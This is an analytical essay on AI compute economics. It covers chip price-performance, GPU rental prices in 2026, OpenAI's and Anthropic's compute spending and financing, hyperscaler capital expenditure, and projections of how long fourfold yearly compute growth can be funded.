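Until mid-2024, a dollar bought only about 6% more performance each year. The pace then rose to roughly a doubling each year as buyers switched to Blackwell. The price of each chip barely changes in these data, so nearly all the measured progress comes from buyers shifting their spending to newer chips. Progress slows once most of the spending has shifted. Average performance per dollar rose by only 2.5% in the last quarter of 2025, and another jump would require another generation of chips.

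For a developer who wants four times as much compute every year, the budget identity turns each pace into a required growth in spending.

| Yearly gain in price-performance | Yearly growth in spending |
|---|---|
| 6% (2023 to mid-2024) | 3.8-fold |
| 36% (low end of the 90% interval) | 2.9-fold |
| 49% (average) | 2.7-fold |
| 66% (high end of the interval) | 2.4-fold |
| 100% (as Blackwell spread) | 2.0-fold |

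The average improvement of 49% a year is a good guide over several years but a poor one for any single year. Chips bought in 2024 offered 23% more compute per dollar than those bought in 2023, and chips bought in 2025 offered 91% more than those bought in 2024. To quadruple the compute bought each year, a developer would have had to raise spending 3.3-fold in 2024 and 2.1-fold in 2025. That is a 6.8-fold increase over two years, close to the 7.2-fold increase that a steady 49% implies. But a developer who planned on the average and raised spending 2.7-fold in 2024 would have bought only 3.3 times as much compute as the year before, instead of four times.

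### The rise in rents

Many AI developers rent their chips by the hour instead of buying them. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* introduced a public index of the rent for an H100 on a one-year contract, based on a monthly survey of more than 100 buyers and sellers. Most rental business is done under contracts of six months or longer, and the parties rarely publish the price. Advertised prices are easier to collect, but they often lag behind contract prices.

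According to SemiAnalysis' *GPU Spot-Contract Composite Index methodology*, the middle of the range for these contracts was about $3.05 an hour in the first half of 2023. It fell to $1.70 by October 2025, then rose 38% to $2.35 in March 2026 and reached $2.40 in April. The April figure was still below the 2023 level, but most people in the industry had expected the spread of Blackwell to push H100 rents down further.

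Better new chips force down the rent of old ones only while the new chips are available. If anyone could rent a Blackwell chip at will, nobody would pay more for the same compute on an H100. But by spring 2026, customers had already booked all the new capacity due to open before August or September. Those who could not get Blackwell chips competed for H100s instead, and AI companies renewed the leases on their old chips, which kept those chips off the market.

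Rising memory prices also kept supply tight, independently of AI chips' own performance. SemiAnalysis reports that contract prices for some types of memory were heading for four to five times their level a year earlier. Server makers raised their prices by more than their costs had risen, and some operators postponed or abandoned new data-centre projects.

The newest chips became more expensive to rent too. The investor Tunguz cites spot prices, the prices for immediate rental, from the Ornn Compute Price Index. Nvidia's B200, a Blackwell chip, rose from $2.31 an hour in early March 2026 to $4.95 six weeks later, and its premium over the older H200 rose from 14% to 57%. A customer who switched from an H200 at the March price to a B200 at the April price paid 2.4 times as much per hour, and got more compute per dollar only if the B200 was more than 2.4 times as fast for their work.

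### What higher rents do to a budget

If a chip delivers h units of compute an hour and rents for r dollars an hour, a dollar buys

q = h/r

so price-performance grows at the rate g_h − g_r. A customer who keeps renting the same kind of chip has a constant h. When the rent rises 38%, each dollar buys 28% less compute, and quadrupling compute requires 5.5 times the spending.

An existing contract shields a developer from part of a price increase until it expires. Suppose a developer rents 100 H100s under contract at $1.70 an hour each and adds 300 more at $2.35. The hourly bill rises from $170 to $875, or 5.1-fold. If all 400 were rented at $2.35, it would be $940.

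Moving to newer chips helps more. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (May 2026) estimated that the price of a chip-hour had risen about 30% that year. Suppose rents for all chips rise by 30% relative to their purchase prices, while new chips offer 49% more performance per dollar of purchase price. A renter who keeps switching to new chips then gets 1.15 times as much compute per dollar (1.49/1.30), so quadrupling compute takes 3.5 times the spending. A developer who buys the chips needs only 2.7 times the spending, unless the shortage raises purchase prices too.

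### Rents in late 2026

Rents were still volatile in the autumn. *AI칩 품귀에 엔비디아 구형 H100도 귀해져⋯임대료 22%↑* (정, 2026) gives Ornn's hourly prices for 7 September as $3.28 for the H100, up 22% from a month earlier, and $6.75 for the B200. But the H100's rent had moved between roughly $2.50 and more than $3 within thirty days, so a comparison of two dates is weak evidence of a trend.

According to Silicon Data figures cited in TMTPost's *11月英伟达B200现货租赁价格较半年前上涨28%*, the spot rent of a B200 was 28% higher in November than in May. Rents rose 22% on one-year contracts and 14% on two-year contracts. The smaller rise on longer contracts suggests that both renters and providers expected the shortage to ease.

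The shortage may already have been easing. In late November, The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* described a sudden surplus in recent weeks. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, reports that SpaceX, which rents out capacity in its data centres, cut its rent for Blackwell chips from $15.50 an hour to about $11. That cut gives its customers about 40% more compute per dollar, nearly a year's worth of average hardware progress. The Information's *Some AI Developers Are Renting Out Servers They Don’t Need* cites brokers who said some AI start-ups were quietly trying to pass on capacity they had rented.

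These reports don't contradict Silicon Data's figures, because rents can fall for several weeks and still be higher than in May. Rents in late 2026 were therefore well above their spring level but had probably stopped rising. It is too early to tell whether the fall will last.

### Why estimates differ

The measured rent of a chip can depend on whether the measure uses actual rentals or advertised prices. In mid-October 2026, an index of actual H100 rentals stood at $2.74 an hour, while the median advertised price was $3.53, according to EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026). Comparing an advertised price from one year with a contract price from the next could therefore show a large fall in rents that never happened.

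The choice of number format matters even more. Our World in Data's *GPU computational performance per dollar* (2025) measures peak speed on 32-bit numbers, though AI training now mostly uses less precise ones. According to figures in the comments on the post *Super-Exponential versus Exponential Growth in Compute Price-Performance*, Nvidia's RTX 4090, a $1,600 gaming card, offers about 24 times as much performance per dollar as an H100 with 32-bit numbers, but only about 6 times as much with 8-bit numbers.

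AI developers still buy H100s, largely because a chip's actual speed depends not only on its peak speed but also on its memory, its software and how quickly it exchanges data with other chips. Suppose an H100 reaches 40% of its peak and a newly installed GB200, whose software is less mature, reaches 30%. The GB200's 76% advantage in peak performance per dollar then shrinks to an actual advantage of 32%. This advantage grows again as the GB200's software improves.

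Part of a chip's price is the seller's profit. Epoch AI uses market prices for Nvidia's chips but values Google's and Amazon's at what those companies pay their manufacturing partners. On this basis, Google's TPU v6e offers about 2.5 times as much computing performance per dollar as Nvidia's GB300. A commenter on the same post noted that Nvidia had revenue of $61 billion in the year to January 2024 and spent $17 billion producing what it sold and $9 billion on research. If Nvidia had charged only enough to cover those costs, a dollar would have bought 2.3 times as much. Nvidia's margin could therefore account for most of Google's advantage.

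People who use AI models pay for tokens rather than chips. Phillips (2026) reports in *AI prices are soaring and crashing at the same time* that token prices fell in 2026 while chip rents rose, and infers that AI companies' costs increasingly exceed what they can charge. The price movements alone don't establish this. If better software doubles the tokens a chip produces per hour, a 40% rise in rent still leaves each token 30% cheaper to produce.

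Estimates of the long-run trend differ as well. In *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)*, Epoch AI estimates that AI chips have historically improved by about 30% a year. At that rate, a developer that quadruples its compute every year must multiply its spending by 3.1 each year instead of 2.7. If it starts at $1 billion a year, it will be spending $276 billion a year after five such increases, instead of $139 billion.

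### The research behind falling prices

Making compute cheaper takes research, and the amount needed has grown. In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), the economists Bloom, Jones, Van Reenen and Webb studied Moore's law in its original sense, the doubling of the number of transistors on a chip about every two years. They estimated the effective number of researchers by dividing the industry's research spending by the wages of skilled workers. By this measure, sustaining the same pace took about 18 times as many researchers in 2014 as in 1971.

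The number of transistors grew about 35% a year over this period, and research effort grew about 7% a year. Each doubling therefore took roughly 14% more researchers than the one before, and that increase compounded over more than twenty doublings.

Suppose, as in the earlier model of algorithmic progress, that each gain gets harder as the technology advances, and that doubling the number of researchers doubles the rate of progress. If the industry had kept its research effort at the 1971 level, then by 2014 the number of transistors on a chip would have grown about 1,000-fold instead of roughly 3 million-fold, and its growth rate would have fallen from 35% a year to 9%.

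Price-performance depends on more than transistor counts. AI chips have also improved through designs suited to AI and less precise arithmetic. Those improvements take research too, which buyers pay for in the price of the chips. In 2023, AMD made little profit and spent $6 billion of its $23 billion in revenue on research. Without that spending, it could have charged about a quarter less for its chips, but it couldn't have developed a new generation.

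## What AI companies and the whole industry spend

Under the budget identity, the yearly growth factor of spending equals the growth factor of compute divided by the growth factor of price-performance. OpenAI and Anthropic rent most of their compute from cloud providers, and this prediction can be compared with their actual bills using company disclosures and press reports.

### OpenAI's bill

OpenAI has disclosed the power capacity of its data centres. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) converts that capacity into H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips that would supply the same computing capacity. The method assumes that the chips OpenAI added each year matched the mix Nvidia was selling a few months earlier. The table combines these estimates with Epoch AI's earlier figure for 2023 and with OpenAI's reported bills.

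| Year | Power at year end (gigawatts) | H100-equivalents at year end | Compute spending in the year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 0.2 | about 100,000 | – |
| 2024 | 0.6 | 384,000 | $6.8 billion |
| 2025 | 1.9 | 1.74 million | $16.3 billion |
| 2026 (planned) | – | – | $50 billion |

Power roughly tripled each year, while compute grew faster, about fourfold a year, because newer chips do more computation per watt. Including its share of the server's power, a GB200 draws 44% more power than an H100 but supplies 2.5 times the compute.

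In 2025, compute grew 4.5-fold but spending grew only 2.4-fold, because buyers got 91% more compute per dollar than in 2024 as Blackwell chips spread (4.5 / 1.91 ≈ 2.4). If price-performance had improved at its average rate of 49% a year, spending would have grown 3.0-fold.

Such close agreement is partly luck, because the bill covers a whole year while the capacity figures are for its last day. The estimate for 2024 is also uncertain. When Epoch AI worked backwards from OpenAI's cloud bill and rental prices at the time, it got 506,000 H100-equivalents for the end of 2024 instead of 384,000, and 1.64 million for the end of 2025, which would mean 3.2-fold growth in 2025. This second method can't be used to test the budget identity, because it derives compute from spending.

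OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, testified that the company would spend $50 billion in 2026, 3.1 times as much as in 2025. In May, Epoch AI expected OpenAI's compute to grow about fourfold again. That would require 2.7 times the spending if price-performance improves at its average rate, or 3.5 times if rents rise 30% relative to chip prices. The planned increase is between the two, as we would expect of a company that signed many long contracts before rents rose. From 2024 to 2026, planned spending grows 2.7-fold a year, which is what the identity gives for fourfold annual growth in compute.

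### Anthropic's bill

Anthropic's spending has grown faster than OpenAI's, which grew about threefold a year. Josh You of Epoch AI, in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, reports $433 million for 2023 and nearly $10 billion for the third quarter of 2026, an annual rate of close to $40 billion. That is a 90-fold rise in a little over three years.

One reason is that Anthropic started further behind and added compute faster. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic had about 209,000 H100-equivalents at the end of 2024 and between 1.1 and 1.3 million a year later, depending on how many of its chips were Amazon's less efficient Trainium2. This five- to sixfold growth in compute should have raised spending almost fourfold, but reported spending rose only 2.7-fold in 2025, from $2.5 billion to $6.8 billion.

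Epoch AI offers several explanations for this gap. Much of the new capacity may have arrived late in the year, in which case Anthropic would have paid for only a few months of it. Amazon's and Google's own chips are also cheaper than Nvidia's. And the capacity estimate relies on a figure of 1.4 gigawatts from a memo in which OpenAI, a rival, told investors that Anthropic was short of compute (Quartz, 2026), so it could be too high or too low.

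Compute and infrastructure cost Anthropic $18.8 billion in the first nine months of 2026, 4.3 times as much as a year earlier, according to the summary of its stock-market filing in Sacra's *Anthropic*. The third-quarter cost was $9.9 billion, up from about $5.6 billion in the second. About half of that, $5 billion, went on short-term compute, which cost more than capacity under long contracts. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) links this expense to the change from an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter to a loss of $567 million in the third.

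Anthropic also agreed to pay up to $15 billion a year for xAI's Colossus 1 data centre, which has about 300,000 H100-equivalents, and part of Colossus 2. If the whole sum were for Colossus 1, the price would be $5.70 an hour per H100-equivalent. The true price is lower because the deal includes part of Colossus 2, but an H100 on a one-year contract cost only $2.40 an hour in April.

But high prices explain only a small part of the three-year trend. If the short-term compute cost twice the normal rate, Anthropic's spending without that premium would have grown 3.9-fold a year since 2023 instead of 4.2-fold. At the average gain in price-performance, that growth in spending implies that its compute grew nearly sixfold a year. Most of the difference from OpenAI therefore comes from faster growth in compute.

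### What the industry spends

Hyperscalers, the largest operators of cloud and internet services, own most of the data centres. Epoch AI tracks the capital expenditure of Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle, which is the money they put into long-lived assets such as chips and buildings. It has been growing about 70% a year. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports $156.1 billion for the first quarter of 2026, within 1% of a projection made in February. If the trend continues, the total will be $770 billion for the whole of 2026 and over $1 trillion for 2027.

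If capital expenditure grows 1.7-fold a year and a dollar buys 1.49 times as much compute each year, the capacity bought each year should grow by a factor of 1.7 × 1.49 = 2.5. This matches Epoch AI's measurement of about 2.5-fold yearly growth in new capacity since 2024, down from roughly sixfold in 2023. The estimates of capacity and price-performance both come from data on chip sales, which makes the match weaker evidence, and capital expenditure also includes buildings and equipment unrelated to AI. Still, the figures suggest that spending on AI chips has grown about as fast as capital expenditure as a whole.

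Epoch AI sees some signs that growth in new capacity has slowed further, but they aren't statistically significant. They may reflect a pause between chip generations, since Nvidia had recorded no sales of its next generation, Rubin, by July.

### Who provides the money

A one-gigawatt data centre costs about $38 billion up front, according to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*. In June, Epoch AI projected that the five hyperscalers' capital expenditure would exceed the cash from their operations in the third quarter of 2026. A company that spends more than its operations bring in has to use its reserves, issue shares or borrow.

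Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) examines how Anthropic's suppliers borrowed to fund its infrastructure. In November 2025, Anthropic announced a $50 billion investment in American infrastructure, although its revenue was then less than $9 billion a year. Investors have since committed to lend nearly all of the $50 billion.

The largest loan, of $34.5 billion, pays for more than a gigawatt of Google's TPU chips. A company created for the deal borrows the money, buys the chips and leases them to Anthropic for five years. Anthropic's lease payments repay the lenders, who can have the chips sold if the payments stop. Broadcom, which supplies the chips, has promised to cover most of any remaining loss on $30 billion of the debt.

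The debt that Broadcom guarantees includes $24 billion at 5.75% interest. The $4.5 billion without a guarantee carries 8.5%. At that higher rate, the $24 billion would cost another $660 million a year at first. The guarantee accounts for only part of the difference, because the guaranteed lenders are also repaid first.

Another $15.2 billion in loans pays for five data centres with 1.43 gigawatts of capacity. The cloud company Fluidstack rents the buildings for Anthropic's use, and Google protects the lenders against part of the loss if Fluidstack stops paying. Even with Google's guarantee, one of the five projects pays 7.75% interest, perhaps because lenders worry about construction delays and the guarantee's limits.

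Epoch AI concludes that finance is unlikely to be the immediate limit on compute. The Information presents the opposite view, that capital has become the main bottleneck. It cites an estimate by Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, that a gigawatt of data-centre capacity costs up to $50 billion, and a projection that data centres could need almost $7 trillion in investment by 2030. It describes a panel of executives who run finance or sales at Nebius, CoreWeave and Lambda, which are much smaller than the hyperscalers.

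Both views may be right about different borrowers. Anthropic had exceptionally fast revenue growth and two large suppliers, Broadcom and Google, willing to guarantee its debts. But if demand for AI collapsed, both suppliers would have to pay on those guarantees just as their own income from AI fell.

### Growing by taking a larger share

A company's compute can grow faster than the world's as long as its share of the total rises. If the company's compute grows at the rate g_F and the world's at g_W, a share that starts at s0 becomes

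s = s0·e^((g_F − g_W)·t)

and reaches 100% after

T = ln(1/s0)/(g_F − g_W)

Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic together used 15–20% of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025. In its illustration, they start with 20% and quadruple their compute every year, while the world's compute triples. Their share then grows by a third each year, to 27%, 36%, 47%, 63% and, after five years, 84%. At that rate, they would have all the world's AI compute after 5.6 years.

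The actual limit would come sooner. Epoch AI reports that the world's AI computing capacity grew 2.6-fold in the latest year measured, and at that pace the two companies would be using all of it after 3.7 years. Other developers' compute is also growing. The five developers with the most compute, including xAI and the AI laboratories at Google and Meta, probably already used a little under half of the world's total at the end of 2025. If all five quadrupled their compute every year while the world's total tripled, they would be using all of it within about two and a half years.

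Not all of the remaining compute is for sale, either. Cloud customers have reserved much of it under long contracts, and Google and Meta need a lot for advertising and recommendations. Anthropic's deal for Colossus 1 shows that a developer can buy out another user, but probably at a high price.

Once the largest developers stop gaining share of the world's compute, their own compute can grow only as fast as the total. They could then keep quadrupling it only if the whole industry quadrupled its compute too.

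### Fourfold growth from $1 trillion

Suppose the industry reaches that point in 2027 with capital expenditure of $1 trillion, the starting figure Epoch AI uses. Quadrupling compute each year then multiplies spending by 2.7 a year if price-performance improves 49% annually, or by 3.1 if it improves 30%. The last column is based on an assumed world output of $120 trillion in 2027, growing 3% a year.

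| Year | Spending, 49% gain ($ trillion) | Spending, 30% gain ($ trillion) | Share of world output, 49% gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.8% |
| 2028 | 2.7 | 3.1 | 2% |
| 2029 | 7.2 | 9.5 | 6% |
| 2030 | 19 | 29 | 15% |

The bill for 2030 would be more than half of annual US economic output, and the bill for 2032 would equal the output of the whole world. Epoch AI considers such growth feasible only if AI starts to speed up economic growth dramatically.

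If spending grew 70% a year, it would reach $4.9 trillion in 2030, about 4% of world output. That would keep new capacity growing at its present, slower rate of about 2.5-fold a year.

### Why compute keeps growing after spending stops

Capital expenditure buys new chips, but the compute available at any time comes from all the chips still running. New capacity is a flow and installed capacity is a stock:

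installed capacity next year = installed capacity now + q·S

where S is the year's spending on new capacity and q is the capacity a dollar buys. If spending levels off, the flow stops rising unless q improves, but the stock continues to grow.

Suppose installed capacity has just tripled to 1 unit, so that two thirds of a unit is new, and spending then stays flat. The table shows installed capacity if price-performance keeps improving 49% a year and if it stops improving.

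| Years after spending levels off | Capacity, price-performance up 49% a year | Growth in the year | Capacity, flat price-performance | Growth in the year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | 200% | 1.0 | 200% |
| 1 | 2.0 | 99% | 1.7 | 67% |
| 2 | 3.5 | 74% | 2.3 | 40% |
| 3 | 5.7 | 63% | 3.0 | 29% |
| 4 | 9.0 | 58% | 3.7 | 22% |
| 5 | 13.9 | 55% | 4.3 | 18% |

In the first case, growth slows towards 49% a year but stays above it. Even with no technical progress, capacity more than quadruples in five years.

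These figures assume that no chips wear out. If every chip lasts five years and price-performance stays flat, the stock stops growing at 3.3 units, because new chips then only replace old ones. If price-performance improves, retirement only reduces the stock after five years from 13.9 units to 12.9, because the old chips are a small part of the total. Owners also have good reason to keep old chips running, because a one-gigawatt data centre costs $38 billion up front but only $0.9 billion a year to operate.

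A company that rents compute doesn't benefit in the same way, because it pays for all its compute every year. If its budget stays flat, its capacity grows only as fast as the rent per unit of compute falls. But if the industry's stock of compute doubled while customers' budgets stayed flat, rents would probably fall quickly, passing some of the benefit to renters.

The projection from $1 trillion is also slightly too low because each year's spending buys the compute added that year, not the whole stock. If a stock that has been tripling every year starts to quadruple, the year's additions must rise 4.5-fold, from two thirds of the existing stock to three times that stock. Spending would have to rise to $3.0 trillion in 2028, not $2.7 trillion, and would be about an eighth higher than projected in each later year.

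### Nesov's slowdown

Nesov's scenario in *Slowdown After 2028* covers individual training systems, not the industry's total stock of compute. It starts from the system that trained GPT-4, the generation of systems behind Grok 3 and GPT-4.5, and OpenAI's site at Abilene in Texas.

| Year | Chips | Operations per second | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 24,000 A100s | 7.2 × 10^18 | – |
| 2024 | 100,000 H100s | 10^20 | $4–5 billion |
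| 2026 | 400,000–500,000 Blackwell chips | 1.1 × 10^21 | $22–28 billion |
| 2028 (projected) | – | 1.5 × 10^22 | $140 billion |

From 2022 to 2026, capacity rose about 160-fold, or 3.55-fold a year. Costs, including buildings and networks, rose 2.35-fold a year between the systems of 2024 and 2026. The budget identity gives nearly the same figure. Capacity grew 11-fold in those two years, or 3.3-fold a year, and price-performance improved 1.42-fold a year, so costs should have risen by 3.3 / 1.42, or about 2.3-fold a year.

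At the same pace, a system would cost $140 billion in 2028, which Nesov considered barely plausible. By 2030 it would cost $770 billion, which Nesov thought nobody would pay unless AI had become far more capable. If the budget stayed at $140 billion, compute would grow only through better price-performance, the slowdown to 1.4-fold yearly growth described earlier. Another 2,000-fold increase would then take about 22 years (ln 2,000/ln 1.4) instead of six.

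A commenter multiplied different factors and predicted a milder slowdown. For the next three years, the commenter expected computing per unit of chip area to grow 1.35-fold a year, the chip area made for AI to grow 1.65-fold, and the share of that area used by the largest training run to grow 1.5-fold. Together, these make the largest run's compute grow 3.3-fold a year, close to Nesov's 3.55. The commenter expected this growth to slow because the largest run's share can't keep rising and AI can't keep taking over factory capacity from other products. Production would then grow 1.3-fold a year and efficiency 1.2-fold, so compute would grow 1.56-fold. At that rate, another 2,000-fold increase would take 17 years.

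The disagreement is mostly about the cost of making chips. If spending is flat, factories can sell 30% more chip area every year only if each unit of area gets cheaper. Nesov doubts that it will, because chips are becoming more complicated to manufacture. Lower profit margins at Nvidia could free up money for some of the extra production, but not for decades.

Nesov's calculation also assumes that a developer doesn't combine each new system with the old one. A second $140 billion system, bought two years after the first, would have about twice its capacity. If the developer could train one model on both, it would have about three times the original capacity instead of twice. This would make the slowdown milder in its first years, much as in the example of the industry's stock, but the long-run rate would still be 1.4.

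The scenario's costs look less extreme than they did in 2025. Nesov thought $770 billion was too much to be spent on a single system in 2030. The five hyperscalers together are on course to spend about that much on everything in 2026. But developers have not put all their new capacity into single training runs. Nesov calculated that the Abilene system could train a model with 4 × 10^27 operations, more than four times the estimate for GPT-6 Astra.

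### Can revenue pay for more?

Nesov made the slowdown conditional on AI falling short of a transformative commercial success. Revenue has since grown very fast. You and Bye (2026), in *An update on AI’s most important number*, add up the annual revenue rates of OpenAI and Anthropic:

| Date | Combined annual revenue rate | Growth since the previous date, as a yearly factor |
|---|---|---|
| Start of 2024 | $2.1 billion | – |
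| Start of 2025 | $6.5 billion | 3.1 |
| Start of 2026 | $30 billion | 4.7 |
| August 2026 | $105 billion | 7.5 |

The total mixes two accounting methods. When customers buy through a cloud provider, Anthropic counts the full price as revenue, while OpenAI counts only its own share. This affects the total's size and probably exaggerates its growth somewhat, because Anthropic has grown faster.

If a company spends a constant share of its revenue on compute, spending grows at the same rate as revenue, g_R, and

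g_C = g_q + g_R

With price-performance improving 49% a year, revenue must grow 2.7-fold a year to pay for fourfold annual growth in compute. If revenue tripled every year, compute could grow 4.5-fold a year. By this measure, the two companies' revenue has grown faster than required.

Anthropic's latest results show its compute spending growing faster than its revenue. In the third quarter of 2026, compute spending rose by nearly 80%, while revenue rose 47%, to $17.0 billion, after rising 144% in the second quarter. Revenue growth of 47% a quarter is still 4.6-fold a year, but revenue per dollar spent on compute fell from $2.08 to $1.72.

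Anthropic has also committed to about $895 billion in purchases and leases, mostly for infrastructure. Half of this is due before 2031, including $70 billion in the year from October 2026. It has $147 billion in cash, short-term investments and available credit. *Anthropic's spending exposes AI's profit problem* (Rubio-Licht, 2026) quotes the company's warning that its revenue depends mainly on how much customers use its models, often without long-term contracts. If demand fell, Anthropic would still owe the payments.

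Even these commitments would not sustain the present trend for long. If Anthropic's compute spending kept growing fourfold a year, it would reach about $100 billion in the year starting in October 2026. By autumn 2028, cumulative spending would exceed everything Anthropic has committed to spend before 2031. Anthropic can sign more contracts, but lenders and suppliers would have to expect several more years of extraordinary revenue growth.

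The whole industry's revenue starts from a much lower level than its spending. You and Bye cite an estimate that the entire generative AI market is approaching $200 billion a year, about a quarter of the hyperscalers' capital expenditure for 2026. Part of that expenditure serves the hyperscalers' other businesses, and the cost of the equipment can be spread over the years it lasts.

Spreading the cost of equipment over its life makes the optimistic case more plausible. If OpenAI's and Anthropic's combined revenue tripled every year, it would reach $8.5 trillion in August 2030, or 6% of world output. On the fourfold path, the industry would spend $19 trillion that year. But if the equipment lasts five years, the cost for 2030 is a fifth of all spending since 2026, or $6.2 trillion. Revenue would cover that, before electricity and salaries. Someone would still have to advance the $11 trillion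 in cash by which that year's spending exceeded revenue.

You and Bye calculate that if AI revenue tripled every year, it would reach the size of today's world economy in about six years. They do not forecast this, and conclude that either growth will slow before then or AI will have reshaped the economy. They think the surge of 2026 may be temporary, like the one after ChatGPT's launch, if it came mainly from coding agents becoming good enough to use widely. If the two companies' revenue passes $300 billion and AI progress then stops in August 2027, they expect AI will still eventually become a trillion-dollar industry as more people adopt it. Revenue on that scale could pay for capital expenditure near its present level, but not for fourfold growth.

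Faster economic growth would raise the limit on AI spending, but would not delay reaching it by much. Suppose the world is willing to put 10% of its output, initially $12 trillion a year, into AI infrastructure. If spending starts at $1 trillion in 2027 and grows 2.7-fold a year, enough for compute to grow fourfold a year, it reaches the limit after 2.6 years with the economy growing 3% a year. If AI raised economic growth to 30% a year, spending would reach the limit only about ten months later. The limit would disappear only if the world economy grew as fast as spending.
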